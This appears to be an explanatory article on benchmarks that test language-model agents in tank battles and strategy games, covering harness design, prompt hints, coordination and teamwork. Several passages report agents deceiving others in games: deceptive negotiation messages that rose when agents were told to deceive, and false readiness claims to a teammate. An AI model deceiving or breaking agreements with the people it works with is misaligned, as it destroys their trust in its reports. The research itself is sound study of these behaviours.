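# Testing language-model agents' teamwork, coordination and deception in tank battles and similar strategy games

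## What a tank-battle test is and what it tries to measure

A tank-battle test is an experiment in which researchers put a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in control of a tank in a simple video game and study how it plays. Usually the tank has a teammate and opponents, and a side wins by destroying the enemy's base while keeping its own. In related tests, the model commands an army or plays a board game instead. Researchers care partly about who wins, but they also want to know whether the models work well together and whether they mislead each other. Companies now run language models in groups that negotiate and share out work, and a game is an inexpensive way to test how they behave in a group.

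In one turn of such a game, the model might receive lines of text with coordinates that place its own tank in the middle of the map. Its teammate is a few squares from the enemy base, and an enemy tank is about as close to their own base, which is unguarded. The model has to reply with a move, a shot or a message to its teammate. If it drives forward, the two of them may finish the attack first. If it turns back, it may save their base, but its teammate will be the one to land the hits on the enemy's. A message could settle who does what, provided the teammate acts on it.

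### How a language model plays a game

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. Something has to connect it to the game. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues write the arrangement as a sum: a language model plus a harness, which is the code that wraps around the model, writes its prompts and processes its answers. A language-model agent, then, is a language model to which a harness repeatedly shows the state of a task, and whose text output the harness carries out as actions. In a tank game the loop runs as follows:

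1. The game program sends the harness the current state: positions, walls, damage.
2. The harness turns this into a text prompt, adding the rules and any notes or messages from earlier turns.
3. The model writes an answer, which should contain a command in an agreed format.
4. The harness picks out the command and passes it to the game.
5. The game moves the tanks, works out which shots hit, adds up points and checks whether anyone has won. If not, the loop starts again.

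The model keeps no memory between turns, so it knows only what the harness includes in its prompt about earlier turns. *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a strategy game in which each model runs a whole economy and army. A teammate's message arrives one turn late and is no longer shown after ten turns. When an agent in such a game breaks a promise, evaluators have to check whether the promise was still in its prompt.

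Researchers borrowed the tank game Battle City, which the Japanese company Namco released in 1985 for the Famicom home console and later in arcades. The player looks down on a map of 13 by 13 squares and drives a tank among brick walls that shells can break, steel walls that usually stop them and water that no tank can cross. Enemy tanks enter from the top of the screen and try to destroy the player's base. The player clears the level by destroying 20 of them, but loses the game if the base is destroyed, even by the player's own shell. Two people can play as a team. In the original, only the human side has a base. In the team stages of the research version, both sides have one, so each team has a base to attack and one to defend.

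Testers like tank battles because the rules fit in a short prompt and it is clear whether a base is still standing. Teammates and opponents also share the same map, which is what appealed most to Wei Wang, Dan Zhang and colleagues, who published the tank benchmark (a fixed test for comparing models) *BattleAgentBench* in 2024. They argued that earlier tests had overlooked situations that combine cooperation and competition, as in badminton doubles, where two players work together to beat another pair. Their benchmark begins with a single tank that only has to reach a base, because testers can't judge an agent's teamwork if it can't find its way across the map.

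The game program can also log every move, shot and message. Artiles and colleagues published replays and full records of all 3,615 of their games. Some of their most useful findings came from reading the conversations alongside the play, and they could not have established these from the win–loss table alone.

### Coordination, teamwork and deception

Coordination means fitting actions together. Two tanks can coordinate without talking, for example when one attacks while the other guards, or when they avoid blocking each other in a corridor. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen language models in one-shot games without messages, telling each model only that the other players were running the same model. They compared the results with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The models could improve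 on that baseline in two-player games, but performance fell substantially in team games with four or more interchangeable agents, particularly when each agent had many possible actions. The larger tank battles put up to eight tanks on a map, so good coordination between two tanks may not carry over to them.

A team can also coordinate well and still lose. Artiles and colleagues paired the two strongest models in their tournament, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and let them chat while they played against a silent team of the same two models. The chatting team won 6 of 24 games. The trouble was the plan the teammates agreed on. In 15 of the games, they endorsed saving up for additional command centres (the bases in this game) while their armies fell behind. Misinformation does not explain the losses, because the researchers checked 33 claims about readiness and found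 none that were false. They then replayed three of the lost games and edited only the chat, so that whenever one player proposed the expansion, its teammate objected. The chatting team won all three. Three games is a small sample, but the reversal is hard to attribute to anything except the plan. A test that scored teammates on how readily they agreed would have rated this pair highly while it was losing.

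Teamwork is the pursuit of a shared goal, even when that means a worse result for oneself. For example, a tank may turn back to guard the base while its teammate collects the points. Without such a sacrifice, an observer cannot tell a teammate from a player whose own interests happen to lead to the same moves. In one stage of *BattleAgentBench*, four tanks each defend a base of their own, and two of them may join forces against a third before turning on each other. Those two may coordinate well, but they share no goal beyond the next few turns. Tanks can also share a goal and fail to coordinate, as when two teammates are both willing to give up points and both go back to defend, leaving nobody to attack.

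Deception is, roughly, trying to make another player believe something that the deceiver takes to be false, so a false message alone does not show deception. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that finished last in the *TextCraft* tournament, sent its teammate 25 messages claiming that its barracks was ready, and 21 of those claims were false. The teammate held back its army to wait for reinforcements that did not exist. Haiku had nothing to gain from misleading an ally, and the researchers treat the claims as mistakes. The same messages would be much harder to interpret if Haiku had sent them to an enemy.

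### What an agent can do and what it does by default

When researchers test teamwork, coordination or deception, they may be asking about an ability, meaning what an agent can do, or a tendency, meaning what it does by default. The two are easy to confuse. An agent that never lies in a hundred games may be bad at lying, or it may be good at it but lie only when asked. The games would look the same either way, so a researcher has to change the instructions and run more games to find out which is true.

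*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how language-model agents played with and without instructions to deceive, using a conquest game modelled on the board game Risk. Four players negotiate in private, and the rules don't bind them to their agreements. Under ordinary instructions, a mixed pool of agents sent a deceptive message in 20.2% of negotiations, judging by the reasoning the agents wrote for themselves, and kept 70.2% of their agreements. In a larger set of games, the unmodified agents won 22.2% of the time. When the researchers told agents to use deception where necessary, their win rate rose to 32.7%, so they had evidently not been making full use of deception before. A tester who watched only the ordinary games would have measured how the agents tended to use deception, and could easily have mistaken that for the most they were able to do with it.

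Even the phrase "by default" needs some care, because every agent plays under instructions, and a prompt to win by any means already influences how a model plays. O'Neill and colleagues point to a tension between the helpful assistant that developers train and the competitive player that a game calls for, which makes models especially sensitive to wording and to how other players behave. Communication can also change behaviour. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) examined social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted to act selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. It found that communication amplified an agent's existing disposition and did not make agents cooperative across the board. Adding a message channel to a tank game may therefore make a selfish agent play more selfishly.

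It is also hard to infer a model's ability from its score. Haiku lost all ten of its tournament games against Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-ranked model. Artiles and colleagues then had a stronger model read Haiku's practice games against simple scripted opponents and write it a short handbook of advice. With the final version of the handbook in its prompt, and no further training, Haiku won 55% of its games against Sonnet. It still never beat the stronger Claude Opus 5, which adapted to Haiku's new opening and defeated it. The original ten losses were therefore poor evidence of what Haiku could do against Sonnet, and a low score is best read as a result for a model under particular instructions.

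### From trained programs to language models

Researchers were using strategy games as testbeds, where they could record and compare how agents behave, long before language models could play them. The best known is StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game in which players build bases and armies. *HLSMAC* (2025) names a StarCraft II research environment from 2017 and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, from 2019 as standards for work on programs that learn a game by playing it repeatedly. SMAC leaves out the base-building. According to *SMACv2* (2022), a separate learning agent controls each military unit, with a limited view and no explicit means of communication. In one of SMAC's 14 scenarios, six units have to block a narrow corridor so that 24 enemies cannot surround them. This scenario is almost purely a test of coordination, but *HLSMAC* objects that SMAC and most tests like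 it focus on handling units and neglect strategy.

Researchers used other games to study what StarCraft did not test. They used the kitchen game Overcooked to study coordination with human partners, and Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, to study coordination under hidden information. In 2022 a team at Meta combined a language model with a planning program and reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiated alliances.

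The tank game in *BattleAgentBench* is a modified version of an open-source program called *battle city ai*, according to the code repository hosted by THUDM, a Tsinghua University group. In the original program, two players each wrote code in advance to control a tank, then tried to survive for two minutes and outscore the other. Destroying a computer-controlled tank earned 200 points and freezing the rival player earned only 5, so players had little reason to target each other. Researchers later added a channel for messages between tanks to study cooperation.

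From about 2023, researchers began using language models as the players. This was a big change because a language model usually gets no practice at the particular game. It reads the rules in its prompt and starts playing. In an early StarCraft II version, the model chose the overall plan and scripts controlled the individual units. *LLMARENA*, from the time of GPT-4, tested 14 models on seven games, including noughts and crosses, poker and Hanabi, and found the most room for improvement in teamwork and in anticipating opponents. Its games mostly tested cooperation and competition separately.

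*BattleAgentBench* belongs to the next group of tests, which combine cooperation and competition. The survey *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) groups it with *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), which scores how well agents collaborate and compete as well as whether they finish the task. By then researchers had settled on terms for the kinds of games they used. *VS-Bench* (2025), for example, sorts its games into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive, where the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. Researchers have also continued to develop cooperative tests. *SMAC-Talk* (Sol and Najjaran, 2026) added natural-language messages to the old StarCraft challenge, and *Benchmarking Language Agents on Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Game Worlds* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) moved from short, tightly structured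 tasks to long games in worlds that a program generates afresh.

The tank results in *BattleAgentBench* (2024) are out of date. The eleven models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and seven small open models, all long since surpassed. In the first stage, where a single tank only has to drive to a base, Llama 3 8B ended up farther from the base, on average, than it started, which is worse than moving at random. A later, anonymous version of the paper covers the same eleven models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on current models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) warns that a one-time game benchmark can go stale as models, prompts and the game software change, and that updating it is costly because the number of pairings to play grows quickly.

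The closest thing to an update is the *TextCraft* tournament of November 2026, in which 18 recent models played a much richer base-destruction game. GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games and Haiku won 4. Nine of the models, from first place to last, also took a quiz about the state of the game, and each answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. Even the last-placed model, which lost nearly every game, could therefore follow a far more complicated game than the one in 2024, when several models could barely steer towards a base.

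## Building the tank game and its text interface

The tank scores from 2024 are hard to interpret without knowing what the models could see, which commands they could give and how much advice they received. *BattleAgentBench* includes the rules, the settings for each stage and the prompt templates, from which a reader could rebuild most of the game. A few details are missing, and some of these gaps affected the models too.

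### The server, the map and the tanks

One server program runs the game. Each tank that a model plays has its own client, a separate program that connects to the server and acts as the harness. According to the code repository for *BattleAgentBench*, the game starts once every client has connected. One script launches the server and all the clients, so a tester only has to pick the models and the stages.

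The researchers took this arrangement from *battle city ai*. That game allows at most four players, which is enough for every stage of the benchmark except the last. It also has a two-minute time limit, whereas the benchmark counts turns, so a model shouldn't be at a disadvantage just because it answers slowly.

The map is 512 by 512 units, with (0, 0) at the top-left corner and the second coordinate increasing downwards. Tanks and bases are 32 by 32 units, and walls are made of blocks of 8 by 8 units.

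Each turn, a tank can carry out one of five commands: move up, move down, move left, move right or shoot. There is no separate command for rotating, so a tank presumably changes direction by moving. Walls and other tanks block its way, but a shot can destroy a wall or tank in front of it.

Each tank controlled by a model starts with 5 health points. The others are non-player character (NPC) tanks, which a simple script moves and fires at random. Each NPC tank has 1 health point, and there are ten of them in every stage except the first. In the 1985 game, enemy tanks went after the player's base, but these hit a base only by accident.

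The published rules omit how far a tank travels in one move, how far a shell flies and how many hits a base can take. It is also unclear whether a tank's coordinates mark its corner or its centre. The prompts allow positions from 0 to 512 in both directions, but a tank whose top-left corner stood at 512 would be off the map. Someone rebuilding the game can settle these points by reading the code, but a model has only its prompt, which lists the health of every tank but of no base. An agent choosing between finishing off the enemy's base and returning to defend its own therefore can't tell how close either is to being destroyed.

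The researchers describe play as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* that gives the next state, and a reward function *R*. To these the researchers add the game's instructions *I* and the observations *O*. The language model serves as the decision rule:

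P(a<sub>t</sub> | i, o<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t</sub>) = LLM(i, o<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t</sub>)

The model takes the instructions *i*, the observation *o* and the state *s* at turn *t*, and its output determines how likely each action *a* is. This formulation fits the first stage, where one tank drives around alone. In all the later stages, the next state also depends on the other tanks, including ten that move at random, so a correct transition function would need every tank's actions as input. The same command in the same position can therefore turn out well in one game and badly in the next. To allow for some of this luck, the researchers ran each stage three times for models accessed through a company's API and five times for open models, with starting positions varied at random within a small area. Three games are still very few when the results depend this much on chance.

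### The seven stages

The stages fall into three levels, which have one agent, two agents, and more than two agents. The table uses the researchers' settings except in the last row, for which they give two different sets of numbers.

| Stage | Turns | Model-controlled tanks | Teams | NPC tanks | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Drive to a base |
| 2 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Drive to a base among NPC tanks |
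| 3 | 80 | 2 | 1 | 10 | Two teammates attack one base and guard another |
| 4 | 80 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Two opponents, each with a base |
| 5 | 80 | 4 | 2 | 10 | Two teams of two |
| 6 | 80 | 4 | 4 | 10 | Four rival single tanks, free to form alliances |
| 7 | 80 | 6 or 8 | 3 or 4 | 10 | Rival pairs, free to form alliances |

The single-tank stages come first so that testers can separate a model's basic competence from its teamwork. A tank that never helps its teammate in a two-on-two battle may be a bad teammate, or it may be stuck behind a wall because the model has confused left with right. Stage 1 helps testers tell which, because the model only has to compare two pairs of coordinates, drive in the right direction and shoot through any wall in its path. Stage 2 keeps the same goal but adds the NPC tanks, which get in the way and can do damage, and the prompt now lets the model destroy any that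 threaten it.

Stages 3 and 4 each have two agents. In Stage 3 they are on the same side and must destroy an enemy base while protecting their own. They can also send messages for the first time. In Stage 4 they are opponents and can't send messages. From Stage 4 on, the tested model controls only the first tank or team, and a fixed reference model controls the others.

Stage 3 is a weak test of teamwork because no model defends the enemy base or attacks the teammates' own. One competent tank could probably do the whole job while its teammate sat still, and the score would not show this because the researchers add the two tanks' points together. In the more demanding Stage 5, two teams of two face each other, each with a base, and models can message only their teammates.

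In Stage 6, four tanks each defend their own base. A tank can win only by defeating the other three, but it may form a temporary alliance with one of them. The researchers call this dynamic cooperation, as opposed to the static cooperation of Stage 5, where partners never change. Stage 7 combines the two, giving each tank a permanent teammate and also letting it make a temporary agreement with a tank from another team.

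The paper describes Stage 7 as having eight agents in four teams, with four bases, but its settings table lists six agents in three teams. Anyone hoping to reproduce the scores should first check basic.py, the repository file that contains the maps. The number of teams affects how much an alliance helps. If there are three teams, any two that join forces have four tanks against the third team's two, whereas if there are four, the remaining two can form their own alliance. A model that is quick to look for allies would therefore probably gain more in the three-team version.

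The stages also do not always change one thing at a time. In Stage 3 the researchers add a teammate, but they also replace driving to a base with attacking one and defending another, lengthen the game by twenty turns, and ask for a longer, more complicated answer. They report that format accuracy, the share of turns on which the harness can read a legal command, fell as the formats became more complex. So if a model does well in Stage 2 and badly in Stage 3, the teammate may not be the reason. Testing a single tank on the Stage 3 task would make a better comparison and would also show how much a second tank adds.

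Games are limited to 60 or 80 turns to keep costs down, because every agent calls a language model on every turn. A full game of Stage 5 can take 320 calls, and one of Stage 7 takes 480 or 640, depending on which count is right. The researchers acknowledge that longer games might raise every model's score. Short games also leave less time for two-phase strategies, such as forming an alliance in Stage 6 and later betraying it.

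### One turn of a late stage

On each turn of a team stage, the client fills in a template with the current data. The model receives the round number, the position, direction and health of its own tank and its teammate's, the positions of the bases, and the position, direction and health of the enemy tanks. It then sees which enemy each tank on its side attacked in the last round, a history of joint attacks, and the map around its own tank. Below this data, the researchers put the goal, the rules and the permitted commands, along with the model's previous command and feedback on how it went.

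The answer has to follow a fixed order. The model first writes out its thinking under three headings:

- the target it wants to attack, with a reason;
- a plan for moving and shooting;
- a plan for cooperating.

The agent then gives one attack command, which names a target and one of the five actions, and one cooperation command. The cooperation command can send a request with a message to a particular tank, continue the current cooperation, end it, or declare that none is needed. The harness searches the answer for these commands by matching text patterns.

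The researchers print one turn from Stage 7, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet controls tank 3, located at (64, 32) and facing right. The model continues attacking tank 5, at (384, 0), which its output describes as the nearest "advanced" enemy tank to its base and a serious threat. ("Advanced" seems to mean controlled by a model.) Its last attack did no damage, and the output gives distance as a possible reason, so the new attack command names tank 5 and moves tank 3 right.

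The model and its teammate, tank 0, had been cooperating against tank 1, but the model now judges tank 5 to be more dangerous. It messages tank 0, asking it to switch targets and help attack tank 5, giving the coordinates and explaining that tank 5 is the greatest threat to their base.

The researchers present this turn as a sign of collaborative ability. It shows that the model could keep track of an earlier plan, revise it and give its partner a reason, which most of the models they tested could not do. But the model wrote that it would *continue* attacking tank 5, so it appears to have abandoned the joint target before it told its partner. It may also have been wrong about why its attack failed. It seems to have assumed that shells have a maximum range, though the rules in the prompt mention none. Tank 5 is a full tank's width higher on the map, so a shell fired to the right from (64,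 32) would probably pass just below it at any distance. Moving right brings the model's tank closer to tank 5 but doesn't line up the shot.

It is also unknown whether the request worked, because the researchers do not print tank 0's next turn. They say the receiving agent can accept or reject a proposal, but their list of cooperation commands includes neither option. The template has no labelled place for incoming messages, which may arrive as part of the history of joint attacks. Anyone rebuilding the game has to decide where messages appear and whether a command to keep cooperating counts as accepting a proposal. These decisions could easily change how often the agents appear to agree.

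### Hints in the prompt

Artiles and colleagues gave the models in their larger game the rules but no strategic hints, while the tank game's designers gave their models several. The hints below are from the Stage 3 template, and the designers say the templates differ mainly in the goal.

After stating the goal, the researchers remind the model that it can cooperate with its teammate to achieve it, and they require a cooperation plan on every turn. Even a model that would never have considered its teammate has to write about cooperation up to 80 times a game. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can cooperate when asked, but it shows very little about whether the model would do so by default.

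The order of the headings could also matter. The model chooses a target and works out how to attack it before it writes its cooperation plan. In the printed turn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose tank 5 and then asked its partner to go along with that choice. If the template had put the cooperation plan first, the model might have stayed with tank 1.

Another line in the prompt advises against changing targets often, because this wastes moves, unless there is a new emergency. The advice is sensible, especially for a weak model that would otherwise wander back and forth. But when a tank attacks the same enemy for ten turns, it is hard to tell whether it is carrying out a plan with its teammate or just following the prompt. In the stages with alliances, the advice could also discourage betrayal, because turning on an ally means changing targets.

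The researchers also instruct the model to shoot immediately when an enemy tank blocks its way. This is harmless in Stage 3 because all the enemy tanks are NPCs. In Stage 6, the tank in the way could become an ally, but a model following the same instruction would shoot before it could propose anything.

The prompt mentions that destroying enemy tanks also earns rewards, but not how much. The researchers award five points for a hit on a base and one for a hit on a tank. A model that spends its game chasing tanks may be making a poor strategic choice, or it may have guessed wrong about how much each target is worth.

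Teammates can coordinate to some extent without sending messages, because each sees which enemy the other attacked in the last round and can attack the same one. If researchers replay a game with messages switched off to learn what the messages contributed, they need to say whether the prompt still includes the teammate's last target.

The history of joint attacks may be the most influential item, judging by work on simpler games. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the prompt showed. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the agents cooperated less as the visible history grew longer. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when shown two past rounds and 20.6% when shown eighty.

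Liu and colleagues then kept the prompts at the same length but replaced the real history with invented records of cooperation. Much of the cooperation came back, so the content of the history had a large effect apart from its length. The tank prompt may slant behaviour in a similar way. If its history lists only the occasions on which tanks attacked together, as the label suggests, it describes a partner who always helps. The written reasoning that the prompt requires could also affect behaviour, since the agents in these social dilemmas often kept cooperating for longer when they answered without it.

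The wording of a prompt can affect how agents play even when the information is the same. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes games in which the prompt included a score for how similar the players were. The agents cooperated less when the researchers gave the same score as a difference, so that 90% similar became 10% different. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* reviews earlier experiments with economic games and likewise concludes that additional information in a prompt can influence language models relatively easily.

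Not every change of wording has an effect, however. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared prompts that ended with "Now make your decision" and "Please make your decision now". It measured how close the players came to an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. The two versions differed by 0.007, with a 95% interval that reached down to zero. Testers probably needn't worry about whether a prompt says "please". The hints in the tank prompt are different, because they add information or recommend a course of action.

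The prompt's language also complicates comparisons, because the tank templates exist in both English and Chinese. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a study of 20,000 plays by individual agents, found that how much models cooperated and how strongly they reacted to the size of the stakes differed substantially between prompt languages. The Chinese and Arabic prompts also described the objective in different words, so language may not explain all of the difference. Comparisons of tank scores between the English and Chinese templates would have the same uncertainty.

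Most of this evidence comes from games in which the players' interests conflict, so it applies best to Stages 6 and 7, where allies expect to fight each other eventually. In Stages 3 and 5, teammates share a goal and have no reason to betray each other, so the history of joint attacks may influence them less.

Testers could measure the effect of these hints by varying the prompt. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) presented the same repeated routing game in eight ways, varying, among other things, whether an agent saw a full transcript or a summary, and whether it saw everyone's past actions or only its own. A similar experiment with tanks could start by including or removing each of two items, the advice about changing targets and the history of joint attacks, which would give four versions of the prompt. If a model's teamwork disappeared in the version with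 neither, much of its earlier score would be due to the hints in the template.

### What the game leaves out

*BattleAgentBench* lists its main limits. The game's mechanics are simple, with no indestructible walls and no partial observation, so every agent sees the full state of the game. The experiments used only a standard form of prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. The paper suggests trying better prompts and better ways for agents to cooperate.

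The breakable walls make the map easier than it looks, because a tank never has to plan a route. It can head straight for its target and shoot through whatever is in the way, whereas the steel walls and water of the original game forced players to find a way round. A team also can't hold a narrow passage against a larger force, as it can in StarCraft's corridor scenario, because the attackers could make another opening.

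The lack of partial observation has a greater effect on teamwork. Each agent receives the positions of the tanks and bases, however far away they are. Walls seem to be the only exception, because the template describes the map just around the agent's own tank, or in front of it in the first two stages. Teammates therefore have little to report to each other. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent its partner the coordinates of tank 5, the partner already had them in its prompt, so the message added only an intention and a reason.

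Artiles and colleagues built a game that limits what each agent can see. Unexplored ground stays hidden, an enemy that moves out of sight leaves only a dated record of its last position, and allies do not share what they see. A message from a teammate may be the only warning that an army is coming. In the tank game, each agent's prompt already shows where the enemies are, so switching off messages removes a way to agree on plans but almost no information about the battle. The test is therefore likely to understate the value of communication to a team. Showing enemy positions also limits the lies that an agent can usefully tell. A tank can mislead another about what it intends to do next, but a lie about an enemy's position will conflict with the other agent's own prompt.

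## Deciding what the model controls

In the tank game, a model makes every move of a single tank. A tester could instead put the model in charge of a whole army, or ask it to write a program that plays in its place. In all three designs, a side can win by destroying the enemy's buildings, but the skills needed to win and the usual reasons for losing are different.

### One model per unit

*BattleAgentBench* has each model steer its tank one command at a time, so the score depends heavily on steering. GPT-4o mini moved in the right direction on 98% of its readable turns in Stage 1, where it drove alone, but on only 69% in Stage 3, where it first had a teammate. A tank moving at random went the right way 48% of the time in Stage 3. Poor steering can therefore lower a model's Stage 3 score even if the model did well in Stage 1.

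Testers could reduce this problem by letting the model name a destination and having the game drive the tank there. The team stages would then no longer test whether the model can navigate, but Stage 1 already does.

This design does have one clear advantage for studying teamwork, because the teammates are separate agents. Each works from its own prompt and can learn its partner's intentions only from the partner's messages and moves. If one model commanded both tanks, it could send one to attack and keep the other at home without telling anyone, which would take planning but no teamwork. A test of teamwork therefore needs at least two agents on a side, however much each one controls.

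### One model per side

In Artiles and colleagues' TextCraft, a single model controls everything a player owns. The game takes place on a 32-by-32 grid, and a player wins by destroying every enemy command centre while keeping at least one of its own. Tournament games with no winner after 250 turns counted as draws.

Each player starts with two workers and 200 resources, and must keep choosing between growing its economy and building its army. A soldier costs 50 and a barracks costs 150. An extra command centre costs 400, as much as eight soldiers, which helps explain why the chatting team that kept saving for one fell behind.

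The right army depends on what the enemy has built. Soldiers do 30% more damage to strikers, strikers do 20% more to marauders, and marauders do 40% more to soldiers. A player who knows the enemy's army can train troops to counter it, but unexplored ground is hidden, so the player has to send a unit to look. A scout costs 25 and sees six squares in each direction, twice as far as a soldier.

Both models submit their orders at the same time, and the game engine then carries them out, so neither model can respond to the other's move before choosing its own. Models won 444 of the 900 tournament games from one starting position and 451 from the other, so neither position gave a noticeable advantage.

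The biggest difference from the tank game is that the engine also finds paths. In one turn that Artiles and colleagues print in full, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent nine soldiers to the same square with a single order. The engine worked out their paths and would keep them walking on later turns until they arrived or received a new order. In the tank game, the model has to choose every step. Leaving movement to the engine also reduces the number of model calls. A two-player TextCraft game took about 224 calls on average, compared with 320 for a full game of Stage 5, even though each TextCraft player was running an economy and an army.

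The model still decides which enemy each unit attacks, so a well-aimed volley results from its choices. Earlier versions of StarCraft II for language models divided control differently. In TextStarCraft II, scripts controlled the units, so a win could depend as much on the scripts as on the model's plan. *LLM-PySC2*, by Li, Ni and colleagues, gave models complete control over individual units. Artiles and colleagues argue that such detailed controls are a high barrier for weaker models. If so, they would bring back the tank game's problem with steering.

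Pathfinding doesn't prevent every basic mistake. In 92 of its 100 tournament games, Haiku followed a pattern that the researchers associate with frequent failed orders and a late army, so part of its low score comes from commands the engine could not carry out. A win or loss also depends on many skills, including running an economy, scouting and choosing targets, and a tester has to read the game logs to find out which ones were weak.

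Designers can also change what the model controls from one release to the next. The published results are for version 1.0.0 of TextCraft, but in version 1.3.2 idle units fire automatically. A model that leaves units idle will probably lose fewer of them in the newer version, so testers shouldn't rank scores from the two versions together.

### A model that writes the player

In StarSkirmish, each model has one hour to write a bot, a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War (the predecessor of StarCraft II) in its place. In the version that McPheeters describes in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), the model starts from a skeleton program that only gathers resources. It can compile its code, play practice games, read reports on them and revise. When the hour is up, the harness collects whatever is in the bot's folder, and that program plays the scored games without further help from the model.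 A game ends when one side has lost all its buildings.

The score depends on how well the model programs and how it uses its hour. The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. GPT-6 Astra, the top model, began playing them early, while its bot was still losing. With only nine models, it is hard to tell whether this practice helped or whether the models that programmed better were ready for strong opponents sooner. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 out of 100 while practising almost entirely against weaker opponents.

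A bot can adapt to its opponent only in ways the model programmed beforehand, so this design reveals little about how the model would react during a battle. It also prevents models from negotiating or making promises. In LLM Skirmish, an earlier test based on the programming game Screeps, models write their scripts between rounds, so they can respond to an opponent then but not during a game.

Bots written by people are much better so far. GPT-6 Astra's bots won only 7% of their games against three of the top ones, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, and no other model did better. McPheeters acknowledges that the one-hour limit contributes to this, but points out that real bot tournaments are harder than these matches, which use only three maps. A model given a week to work instead of an hour might do far better.

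McPheeters has published two versions of the benchmark, less than three weeks apart. The first appeared in *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026).

| | Version 0.1 (26 September 2026) | Version 0.2 (15 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The same neutral harness for every model | Each company's own coding tool |
| Reasoning effort | High | The highest setting each model offers |
| Models | 10 | 9, several of them new |
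| Opponents | 9 competitive human-written bots, 3 demonstration bots and the other models' bots | 10 competitive human-written bots and 3 demonstration bots |
| Score | Based on Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses; 0 is the weakest demonstration bot and 100 is Stardust | Share of games won, from 0 to 100 |
| Top places | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied, with GPT-6 Sol next | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.1 Sol, then Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 roughly tied |

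Claude Opus 5.5 went from a tie for first place to a tie for third. The harness, effort setting, opponents and scoring all changed at once, so this drop does not establish that Anthropic's coding tool makes the model perform worse, or that GPT-6 Astra gains more from extra reasoning. Extra reasoning could even hurt under a time limit, because a model that thinks for longer has less time to practise. Part of the drop is due to new competition from GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which were not in the first version.

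The September and October scores are on different scales, so a 40 in one month is not equivalent to a 40 in the other. Luck also affects what a model writes. Each model had five runs in version 0.2, and the best and worst were 8 points apart for Claude Opus 5.5 and 18 for Gemini 4 Argon. The three models tied for third scored between 37 and 39, so their order could easily change if McPheeters ran the test again.

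GPT-6 Astra's high rank is more secure because it came first or joint first with two different harnesses and two ways of scoring. However, its clear lead in version 0.2 shows how the model performed with OpenAI's coding tool at the maximum setting, so the lead can't be attributed to the model alone.

McPheeters could check how much the scoring mattered with little extra work, because the bots in version 0.1 also played the human-written and demonstration bots. Their plain win rates in those games would show whether the ranking changes. Separating the effects of the harness and the reasoning effort would take new runs, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each using both kinds of harness at both effort settings.

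### Turns or a running clock

TextCraft waits for both models, however long they take to answer. In STAR, the wargame in *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models command opposing armies on a map of 15 by 15 hexagons. The game has one mode in which the models take turns with no time limit, and another in which the battle continues while they work out their moves.

Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, won all of its turn-based games but only 21% of its real-time games. Of the two versions of Qwen3-30B tested, the one that reasons at length won 50% of its turn-based games and 42% of its real-time games, while the one that answers directly won 23% and 73%. Win rates aren't strictly comparable between the two modes because each had a different set of models. But both versions of Qwen3-30B faced a similar field within each mode, so differences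 in opponents can't easily explain the reversal.

A timed score also depends on the computers that run the model. Li and colleagues attribute the strong real-time results of GLM-4.6, which came first, partly to highly optimised servers. The same model would probably rank lower on slower machines. Timed play suits a tester who wants to know whether a particular service can keep up with events, but turn-based play is a fairer way to compare strategy.

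Testers can limit deliberation without rewarding fast servers by capping the amount of text rather than the time. Artiles and colleagues allowed each model 10,240 tokens, or word fragments, per call. If a model ran out before finishing its orders, the harness prompted it once more for the orders alone. This happened in only 0.35% of tournament turns, partly because the researchers had excluded reasoning settings that often reached the limit.

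### Text or images

*TowerMind* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a tower defence game, in which the player builds towers along roads to stop waves of enemies from reaching a base. Each model played five levels with a text description of the game, and again with a screenshot added to show where everything was.

The evidence that screenshots help is weak, although Wang and colleagues conclude that they do. Average scores rose for five of the seven models, but the largest gain, GPT-4.1's, was from 33% to 42% of the score of human experts, with standard errors of 10 and 8 points. The share of commands that the game could carry out fell for five of the seven. GPT-4.1's dropped from 86% to 75% of the human rate, with standard errors of only 2 and 3 points. The screenshots may have helped some models choose better actions, but the evidence that they led to invalid ones is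 stronger. They also lengthened a game from about 7 minutes to 15.

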